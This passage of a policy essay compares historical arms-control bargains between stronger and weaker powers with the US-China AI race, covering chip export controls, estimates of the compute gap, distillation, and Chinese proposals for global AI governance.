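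Two unrelated admirals named Kato disagreed within the Japanese delegation. Kato Kanji, the senior naval expert, insisted on 70%, but Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, overruled him. According to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese official archive JACAR, the minister did so because of the financial burden and to cooperate with the United States. The navy was by then taking about a third of Japan's national budget. In a message he dictated for the Navy Ministry during the conference, he reasoned that Japan could not fight without money, that only the United States could lend it enough, and that the United States was also its most likely enemy.

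He also saw a military benefit. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* records his view that a treaty would force the Americans to reduce their fleet too, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. A ratio of 60% was worse than the 70% Japan had, but it could be much better than what Japan would have after ten more years of building against a far richer country. In the bargaining models, a deal only had to leave Japan better off than the arms race it expected to lose.

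Kato also got something in return. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he broke the deadlock by accepting the American ratio and asking for a concession, which became Article XIX of the treaty. It banned further fortification of many Pacific islands that the three powers held. The United States could not turn Guam or the Philippines into strong forward bases, so an American fleet would have to fight far from its main support at Hawaii. This made the 60% ratio less of a disadvantage in the waters Japan cared about most.

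Hughes had an advantage in these talks because Americans were reading Japan's telegrams. The "Black Chamber", a codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code before the conference. According to the U.S. Army, the office deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages. In a telegram of 28 November, which Yardley later published, Tokyo allowed its delegates to fall back to 65% and, if necessary, to accept 60% in return for a guarantee on Pacific defences.

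Hughes arrived with a plan and changed it little, so Markle's master's thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985), concludes that he used the telegrams mainly to confirm decisions he had already made. Some popular histories say the codebreakers won the negotiation, which Markle thinks gives them too much credit. Knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio would still have made it easier for Hughes to refuse 65%. A leader in a real race would rarely have such a good estimate of what the weaker side would settle for.

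The leader had its own reasons to agree, as American public opinion strongly favoured disarmament and the race was straining the finances of all three countries. Britain had the largest fleet afloat in 1921, but according to 1914-1918-online it could only have come third in a continued race, so the offer of equality with the United States was a good one. Britain expected to fall behind and accepted the limit almost at once.

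The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so competition moved to those ships, as did the dispute inside the Japanese navy. Kato Kanji may have been less hostile to the treaty in 1922 than people later supposed, since he praised the conference in public when he returned home. But by 1930, when the powers met in London to limit the smaller ships, he was chief of the Naval Staff and leading the opposition. The American ambassador, Castle, forwarded a newspaper report of Kato objecting to a 60% ratio in heavy cruisers (*The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*). The government signed the London treaty anyway, and in November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi.

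By 1934 Japan no longer accepted the ranking. *The Method and Main Points of Enlightening Public Opinion* (1934), official guidance from that October for shaping public opinion, begins with every country's "national right" to sufficient military forces. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for all three navies. This level cap would have let Japan build up to equality, and the United States and Britain refused it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, walked out of new talks in January 1936, and was free of all the limits at the end of that year.

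The frozen ranking lasted about 14 years. It depended on Japanese leaders who believed the country could not afford an arms race, and Kato Tomosaburo, the most persuasive of them, died in 1923.

### The Soviet Union and the American bomb, 1946

The gap was widest in 1946, when only the United States could make atomic bombs. It had already used two and, by the middle of that year, had components for about nine more. If being far behind makes a country want limits, the Soviet Union should have had a strong desire for them.

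On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect and license the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working.

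Most of the plan came from an earlier American report by Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and a group of scientific advisers. Baruch added the emphasis on punishment and the removal of the veto. He believed a ban without enforcement would be worthless, because a country that cheated could have a bomb before the others could respond.

Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly on atomic bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up independent work on atomic energy at the start, while the United States kept its bombs through a transition of uncertain length and the knowledge of how to make them afterwards. Moscow also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority. Although the ban was formally equal, the Soviet Union would have stopped before building its first bomb, while the United States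 and its allies decided when the system was good enough for the Americans to disarm.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, offered a treaty that reversed the order. Countries would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A committee would work out methods of control. This was a level cap set at zero, and only the United States had any bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union could have continued secret research in the meantime, with no inspectors to find it.

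The United States would not give up its atomic bombs until a system of control was in place. President Harry Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. The same month, the US military tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 30 December the UN commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. In 1947 Moscow accepted periodic inspection of declared sites, which Washington considered too weak to detect cheating.

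Neither country had paused its weapons work while it negotiated. Joseph Stalin had set up a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. The American stockpile grew to about 50 weapons by mid-1948.

Two historians give reasons to doubt that a fairer American offer would have worked. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), thought that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required for an agreement. David Holloway, who had access to more Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubted that greater American openness would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb. If Holloway is right, Gromyko's proposal was mostly a way to put pressure on the United States while Soviet scientists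 caught up. It could also have been sincere in the narrow sense that Stalin would have been glad to see the American bombs destroyed. Either way, the weaker power's proposal was weak evidence of whether it would stop racing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that Cold War arms control started late because the Soviets wanted to catch up before discussing limits. He thinks China needs to discuss them now because it is behind in AI and therefore vulnerable to American pre-emption. But the Soviet Union of 1946 was also behind and vulnerable, and it responded by building its own bomb. Ferguson's partial answer is that Truman's government showed great restraint while it had the nuclear monopoly, and he thinks today's American leaders show far less. Less restraint might make a weaker rival more eager for a deal, but it might also make the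 rival doubt that the stronger side would keep one. Ferguson also worries that Beijing could respond by moving against Taiwan, a concern raised in the Cairo Review essay as well.

### Gorbachev, Reagan and the laboratory, 1986–87

Forty years later, the Soviet Union had roughly as many strategic nuclear weapons as the United States and more intermediate-range missiles, but it was behind in its economy and in electronics. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme announced in 1983 to shoot down missiles partly from space, threatened to shift the competition to those areas.

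In October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, privately warned colleagues that the country would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. Archives are unlikely to contain much more direct evidence for the incentive argument.

A few days later Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik, in Iceland, and proposed a large package of arms limits. Both countries would halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In exchange, both would promise to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and confine research and testing of space-based defences to the laboratory. The laboratory limit applied equally to both countries, but the programme it would stop was the American one.

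Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal. They accepted the outline of the strategic cuts and agreed to limit intermediate-range missiles to none in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere. They even discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but he wanted to test missile defences outside the laboratory during that time and be free to deploy them afterwards. Gorbachev would not sign the rest unless the text confined testing to the laboratory, and the summit ended with no agreement.

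Reagan believed that a missile defence would protect both countries against cheating and against some future madman with a missile, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev did not take the offer seriously. He replied that the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union, referring to the trade controls in force during the talks. Those controls had made it harder to believe an offer that might otherwise have compensated the weaker side.

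Gorbachev then gave up the link. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom he had just released from internal exile, told a Moscow forum that SDI would be a "Maginot line in space", expensive and easy to get round. Sakharov said the Soviet Union should stop making other agreements depend on it. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged him to separate the issues. On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December.

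The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. The treaty also let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases and monitor one of its missile factories. The Soviet Union gained too, because the treaty removed American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could have hit targets in its western regions within about ten minutes.

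People who credit American pressure with ending the Cold War see this as a success for SDI, arguing that Moscow made concessions because it could not match the technology. But in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), the Russian arms-control specialist Pavel Podvig found from Soviet documents that SDI had worried Soviet leaders but was not decisive in bringing about agreements, and that it had seriously complicated the negotiations. Soviet planners soon turned to cheaper countermeasures, such as better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, instead of copying the American programme.

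The order of events supports Podvig's view but doesn't prove it. Gorbachev sought a limit on SDI because he feared it, but he never got one. The INF Treaty became possible when he decided he could accept a treaty without that limit. By late 1987 he also had less to fear, because Congress was refusing to fund tests that broke the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. A defender of the pressure theory could reply that SDI was part of a wider economic strain that made him want agreements of some kind. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying a technological lead can make a rival accept limits on that technology.

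### Who got the limit they wanted

Weakness did lead countries to seek limits. Kuropatkin, Kato Tomosaburo and Gorbachev all wanted an agreement partly because they thought their country could not afford the alternative. The weaker side usually asked for limits that would hold the stronger side back, and the stronger side usually refused. The United States would not destroy its bombs first in 1946 or keep SDI in the laboratory in 1986. In the 1930s, the United States and Britain rejected the common upper limit that Japan wanted. France did not have to refuse anything in 1899, because Russia never pressed the question of the new French gun.

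The stronger power agreed to limits in 1922 and 1987, both times on favorable terms. The Washington treaty kept the United States ahead of Japan, though the United States made concessions on its Pacific bases, and the INF Treaty removed more Soviet missiles than American ones. Japan is the encouraging example for those who hope chip restrictions will lead China to accept limits that keep it behind. Even there, the pressure came from the ships the Americans were building, without any cutoff of Japan's steel. The treaty also left Japan with a grievance that its navy acted on after the moderates lost control.

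A request for limits is poor evidence that a country has stopped competing. Russia was arranging to buy quick-firing guns when it sent out its invitations, and the Soviet Union was building a reactor while Gromyko argued for a ban. Their rivals had good reason to ask what each country was buying or building before they trusted its proposals.

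## American chip controls and whether China expects to fall behind

What China buys and builds may be a better guide to its expectations than what its diplomats propose. The incentive argument holds only if Chinese leaders expect to lose the AI race, and they could be behind without expecting to lose. China has far less compute than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind the American ones, a lag its leaders might be able to tolerate for years. They might also expect the gap in compute to shrink as Chinese chips improve.

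### Four years of chip rules

The controls have gone through several versions since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under their limits. Most versions use a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The H100's TPP is about 15,800.

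| Date | Rule for selling chips to China | Best Nvidia AI chip China could buy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed at a TPP of 4,800 or more, if the chip also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more | H800 |
| October 2023 | Licence needed at a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the data speed, and at lower scores for chips that pack their performance into a small area | H20 |
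| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 too | Weaker chips only |
| July 2025 | Washington promises licences for the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Washington considers licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 | H200 |

The October 2022 rule also restricted the supply of tools and American staff to Chinese factories making advanced chips, such as processors of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or newer. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the processing power of the chips they replaced but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The lower transfer rate slowed large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly swap results, but did not prevent them. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that startled American investors in early 2025.

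In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-speed test, a change that brought both chips under the controls. It also added a test of "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A lower tier of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400 or, for some smaller chips, a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its very fast memory, which the rule did not limit, made it good at running finished models, though it was weak at training new ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises officials for taking months to act on chips of this kind despite warnings.

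The Biden administration's last large step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out. Most other countries would each have faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, meant partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, which describes the law as unclear in the interim.

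In April 2025 the US government required licences for H20 sales to China. It promised in July to grant them, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25% cut. The H200 matches the H100's processing speed, which gives it more than six times the H20's TPP, and it has more and faster memory than the H100. The January 2026 rule limited sales to China to half the number sold in the United States, and its ceilings on TPP and memory speed excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

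The November 2026 rule on remote access sets the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, enough to run or adapt a small model but far too few for a frontier project. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres linked into one system count together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. Those already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

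### How large the compute gap is

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. This ratio compares national totals and depends heavily on which chips count as China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies make, buy, smuggle and rent abroad, converting each to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by an H100's, and estimates that China has about an eighth of the world's AI compute. The rest of the world combined would then have only seven times as much as China, so Parrack's ratio of nine for the United States alone probably includes fewer rented or smuggled chips in China's total, or reflects a later date. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the ratio at roughly seven in November 2026.

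Rented chips could greatly affect whether China expects to fall behind. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign compute at 1 million H100-equivalents this year and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that about 2 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025. Renting may therefore supply a quarter or more of the compute that Chinese companies use. The forecast dates from October, before the new rule.

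Epoch AI also compared the two countries' largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity by identifying cooling units in satellite images, because the heat that cooling can remove limits the power that computers can use. They estimated 286 megawatts for the four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, three of which were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available about four months before each building opened, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

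That makes 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger had taken only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, so the figure is a better guide to the largest single system China can assemble in one place than to how the two countries compare overall. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

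In a television interview on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said of China's effort to build its own chips that "they are probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He gave no number or method, but measurements of Huawei's chips roughly support his claim. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which began shipping in 2022. So Huawei is about four years behind, and Epoch AI expects it to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

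Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million this year, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Weighted by performance, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that this percentage will fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

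The main reason is that China has barely begun to make high-bandwidth memory. About a third of this year's Ascend chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much of this memory as China makes would raise that to only about 11%. Huawei plans to make up for its older manufacturing process by stacking layers of circuits, but its first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips.

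American officials have sometimes exaggerated the gap. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) cited testimony by Trump administration officials and told a Senate committee that about a hundred American-designed chips were probably being made for every Chinese one. Epoch AI's estimates for that year are 4.5 million chips for Nvidia and 800,000 for Huawei, a ratio of less than six to one before adjusting for quality. A side that overestimates its lead may offer too little to get a deal, as in the worked example.

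Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute gap to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even if the US lifted all limits on chip sales, Chinese companies would still have less money to buy chips.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

Wang estimates that the leading American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of the Chinese ones, and Brookings puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind. China has stayed this close with about a ninth of the compute. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, American policymakers again debated the size of their lead.

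Part of the explanation is that compute has diminishing returns. Brundage and Werner point out that ten times the compute brings much less than ten times the performance. Parrack's figures show the same effect. The United States has nine times as much compute as China, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of experiments running at once.

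It is also easier to gather enough chips for one good model than for a whole industry. RAND argues that controls affect a country's AI ecosystem more than any individual training run. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on its best model but may then have too few left to test ideas or serve customers. The national shortage then reduces experiments and slows service much more than it lowers the best model's scores.

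The most disputed explanation is distillation. A developer sends a very large number of questions to another company's stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. It gets some of the benefit of the other company's research without paying for the compute behind it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

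Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, treats Kimi K3 as a case of this dependence. But the evidence on how much distillation matters is thin. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

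Whether China should expect to fall behind depends partly on whether its developers can keep making up for their compute shortage through distillation and talent, a question Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines. The shortage is severe. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two prominent Chinese developers, combined. A model trained on another model's answers mostly learns what the other can already do, so distillation can keep a developer within a few months of the leader but is a poor way to get ahead. It also depends on access that American companies can restrict.

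By late November 2026 the United States was acting against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a technology newsletter, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. It is too early to tell whether that will last. If the lead depended only on Parrack's figure of 1.9, American laboratories would gain almost eleven months of Chinese-speed research on their rivals every year. The lead has grown much more slowly than that, presumably in large part because of copying. But Parrack's estimate reflects how useful AI has recently become in AI research, so the model gap could begin to follow the compute gap more closely.

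Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes that prediction. It argues that developers use compute to find better algorithms, which let them do more with the same compute, and that tighter controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its argument is still the best case for thinking that China could be months behind now and expect to be years behind later.

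### Chips that China turned down

Beijing has had a chance to ease China's chip shortage by buying American chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Full orders would have totaled about 750,000 chips, with almost as much combined processing speed as all the chips Huawei will make this year. Yet an American trade official said in July that very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

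Chinese companies probably wanted the chips and their government did not, although Bessent's phrase "paucity of orders" suggests that nobody in China wanted them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chipmaking. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia had also sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but that is weaker evidence because the American licence requirement covered most of those months.

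If Beijing expected the race to end within two or three years, it would probably have taken the H200s. CFR estimates that 3 million of them would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Refusing them makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and wants Huawei to have a guaranteed market, or if it doubts that the supply would last after two American reversals on the H20 in four months. But China gave up less compute than it might seem, because Chinese companies could rent similar chips abroad. If the November rule works, Beijing's next decision on H200s will be a better test of its confidence.

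Huawei's chips have meanwhile become useful for running models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Epoch AI's analysis helps explain why running models came first. One version of the 950 uses slower memory that China can make in quantity, and Huawei designed that version for reading a user's request, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer.

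Training models on Chinese chips is harder, but Chinese companies are trying to do it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs, and The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek expected Huawei training chips from the last quarter of 2026. The delivery company Meituan claims it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

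Electricity is the one input that China has in abundance. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Yew and Wen think this could help China narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a handicap, and Huawei already links hundreds of them into single systems to compensate for their individual weakness. But cheap power can't replace the chips that Huawei lacks the memory to build.

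### A different race

Chinese leaders may also care less about having the best model. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% of potential users by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Chhabra describes China as concentrating on spreading AI while it is behind at the frontier, by offering its companies and products as alternatives to Western ones. Open-weight models help because foreign companies can run them cheaply on their own computers.

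As in Stafford and Trager's model, a country has less reason to sign a deal to escape the race if it is in second place but its companies still sell good, cheap AI around the world. That might change if the leader's systems became so much better that they gave it a decisive military advantage or took over the work that second-best models now do.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies until a final list takes effect. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The proposal suggests that China doesn't expect its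 AI industry to become irrelevant soon, because a government that expected that would have little reason to protect the industry. But the controls could also be leverage in negotiations or retaliation against Washington, and neither would require much confidence in Chinese AI.

### What people in China say they expect

The most detailed statement comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026. A record of the meeting leaked in July, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it to a Chinese business newspaper (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). Liang said that China was six to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked compute, not talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI by up to 18 months*. According to extracts published by 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*,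 DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was trying to catch up with the Americans with a twentieth of their compute.

Yet Liang saw a historic opening for Chinese chips and thought Huawei could replace Nvidia within a year, according to *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), a report from Taiwan's TechNews. His view may be compatible with Epoch AI's forecast. Huawei's output this year is about 44 times what DeepSeek had, so Huawei could easily replace Nvidia as DeepSeek's supplier while China remained far behind the United States. Liang himself named production capacity as the bottleneck.

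Liang also expected the biggest gains to come later. He thought AI would next learn to learn continually and then become able to develop its own successors. Someone who believes this has a reason to keep going from behind, since today's ranking will not settle much. By Parrack's and Anthropic's reasoning, however, AI that does research would turn a lead in compute into a lead in models. Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to be hopeful about the future but not to exaggerate how far behind he was.

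Other Chinese engineers have been gloomier. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) covers a round of such comments from January. Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. That is close to the bottom row of the worked example, where the laggard will accept quite a poor deal. But Lin was estimating the chance of coming first, and he doesn't decide what Beijing would sign.

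People closer to the government tend to sound more confident. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. Anthropic observes that in China it is mainly officials and state media who call the controls futile, and suspects they are trying to influence Washington. That is plausible, since a government that wants the controls lifted has little reason to admit they hurt.

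Xi Jinping has been franker than most. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he spoke of shortcomings in "basic theory and key core technologies" and of the need to "face up to the gap". Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, quotes this as a rare admission of vulnerability. In the same remarks, Xi told officials to "firmly seize the initiative", so he expected them to close the gap. There is no public record of Xi privately warning his colleagues that China would lose, as Gorbachev warned his.

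## What China has asked for in world AI governance

Chinese leaders rarely discuss in public whether they expect to lose the AI race, but since 2023 their government has published several proposals for governing AI worldwide. China has asked for safety procedures and, at much greater length, for access to technology and an equal say in the rules. Neither the two main proposals nor Xi Jinping's 2026 speech on the subject asks for a binding limit on how capable a frontier model may be. If chip controls had created demand for safety limits, some of that demand should appear in the proposals.

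| Text | Access and an equal say | Process rules | Level cap or frozen ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source sharing, an end to "unilateral coercive measures", a UN institution | Testing by level of risk, ethics reviews, traceable systems under human control | None |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Fewer technology barriers, more computing power and data, help for poorer countries | Risk assessments, testing, shared information about threats, emergency response | None |
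| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Open source, a central role for the UN, training for developing countries | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, human control | None |

### The requests in order

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and opposed using monopolies and coercion to disrupt AI supply chains. The text names no country, but the United States had just tightened its chip controls.

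An equal right to develop AI rules out freezing countries' ranking in AI. It could be compatible with the same cap for every country, but China didn't propose one. It came closest to asking for restraint when it called on major countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It also supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution for AI. Such a body might eventually set a cap, but China wanted decisions by consensus, which would let any member block one.

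The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. It is milder than the initiative, suggesting that countries "reduce and remove technology barriers" rather than condemning coercive measures. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Most of the others promote building and using more AI, through faster construction of data centres, shared datasets and "bold experimentation".

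Two details in the plan matter for a deal between rivals. It encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories and ways to recognise each other's safety assessments. Such recognition would require some agreement on what counts as safe. The plan also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. This wording allows governments to hold some technology back but leaves open who decides what is sensitive. Washington and Beijing would presumably disagree first about advanced chips.

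China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards project in China. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists among WAICO's aims broader cooperation, more access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI. The first two aims are about access, and the third amounts to process rules at most.

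WAICO would be a poor place to seek a level cap anyway. A cap helps the country that is behind only if it binds the leader, and China set up WAICO as an alternative to bodies led by the United States and its allies. If only WAICO's members adopted a cap, China would be the country most likely to reach it.

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the World AI Conference the day after the signing, put openness first and safety second. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and later for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was the first time Xi was known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. This is a notable change in how Xi describes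 the danger, but the remedies he proposed were still process rules.

Xi praised the UN's role but did not take up an existing proposal for "red lines", which are binding thresholds for AI development. More than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state had urged the UN to establish them in 2025. A week before Xi's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities for AI governance, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. The global framework Xi wanted "at an early date" would instead align countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards.

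The most recent text comes from experts on the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen. The committee published a report on frontier AI safety there in November 2026. According to *People's Daily* (2026), the report maps the risks, identifies gaps in governance and recommends closer global coordination. Zeng Yi, the committee's chair, told Guangming Online (2026) that stronger safety was not meant to limit development, and cited research in which a model became much safer without any real loss of ability. He also wanted countries to tell each other about safety incidents, so that the same accident doesn't happen repeatedly in different places. This process rule would be fairly demanding, because governments would have to admit to failures that a rival might exploit.

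The committee does not speak for the Chinese government. The World Internet Conference's report from the previous year, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge among its contributors, along with Chinese companies and research institutes. But if Beijing had wanted to test foreign interest in a cap without committing itself, it could conveniently have used an expert committee. The committee's chair instead reassured people that safety and rapid progress go together.

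### What the missing cap tells us

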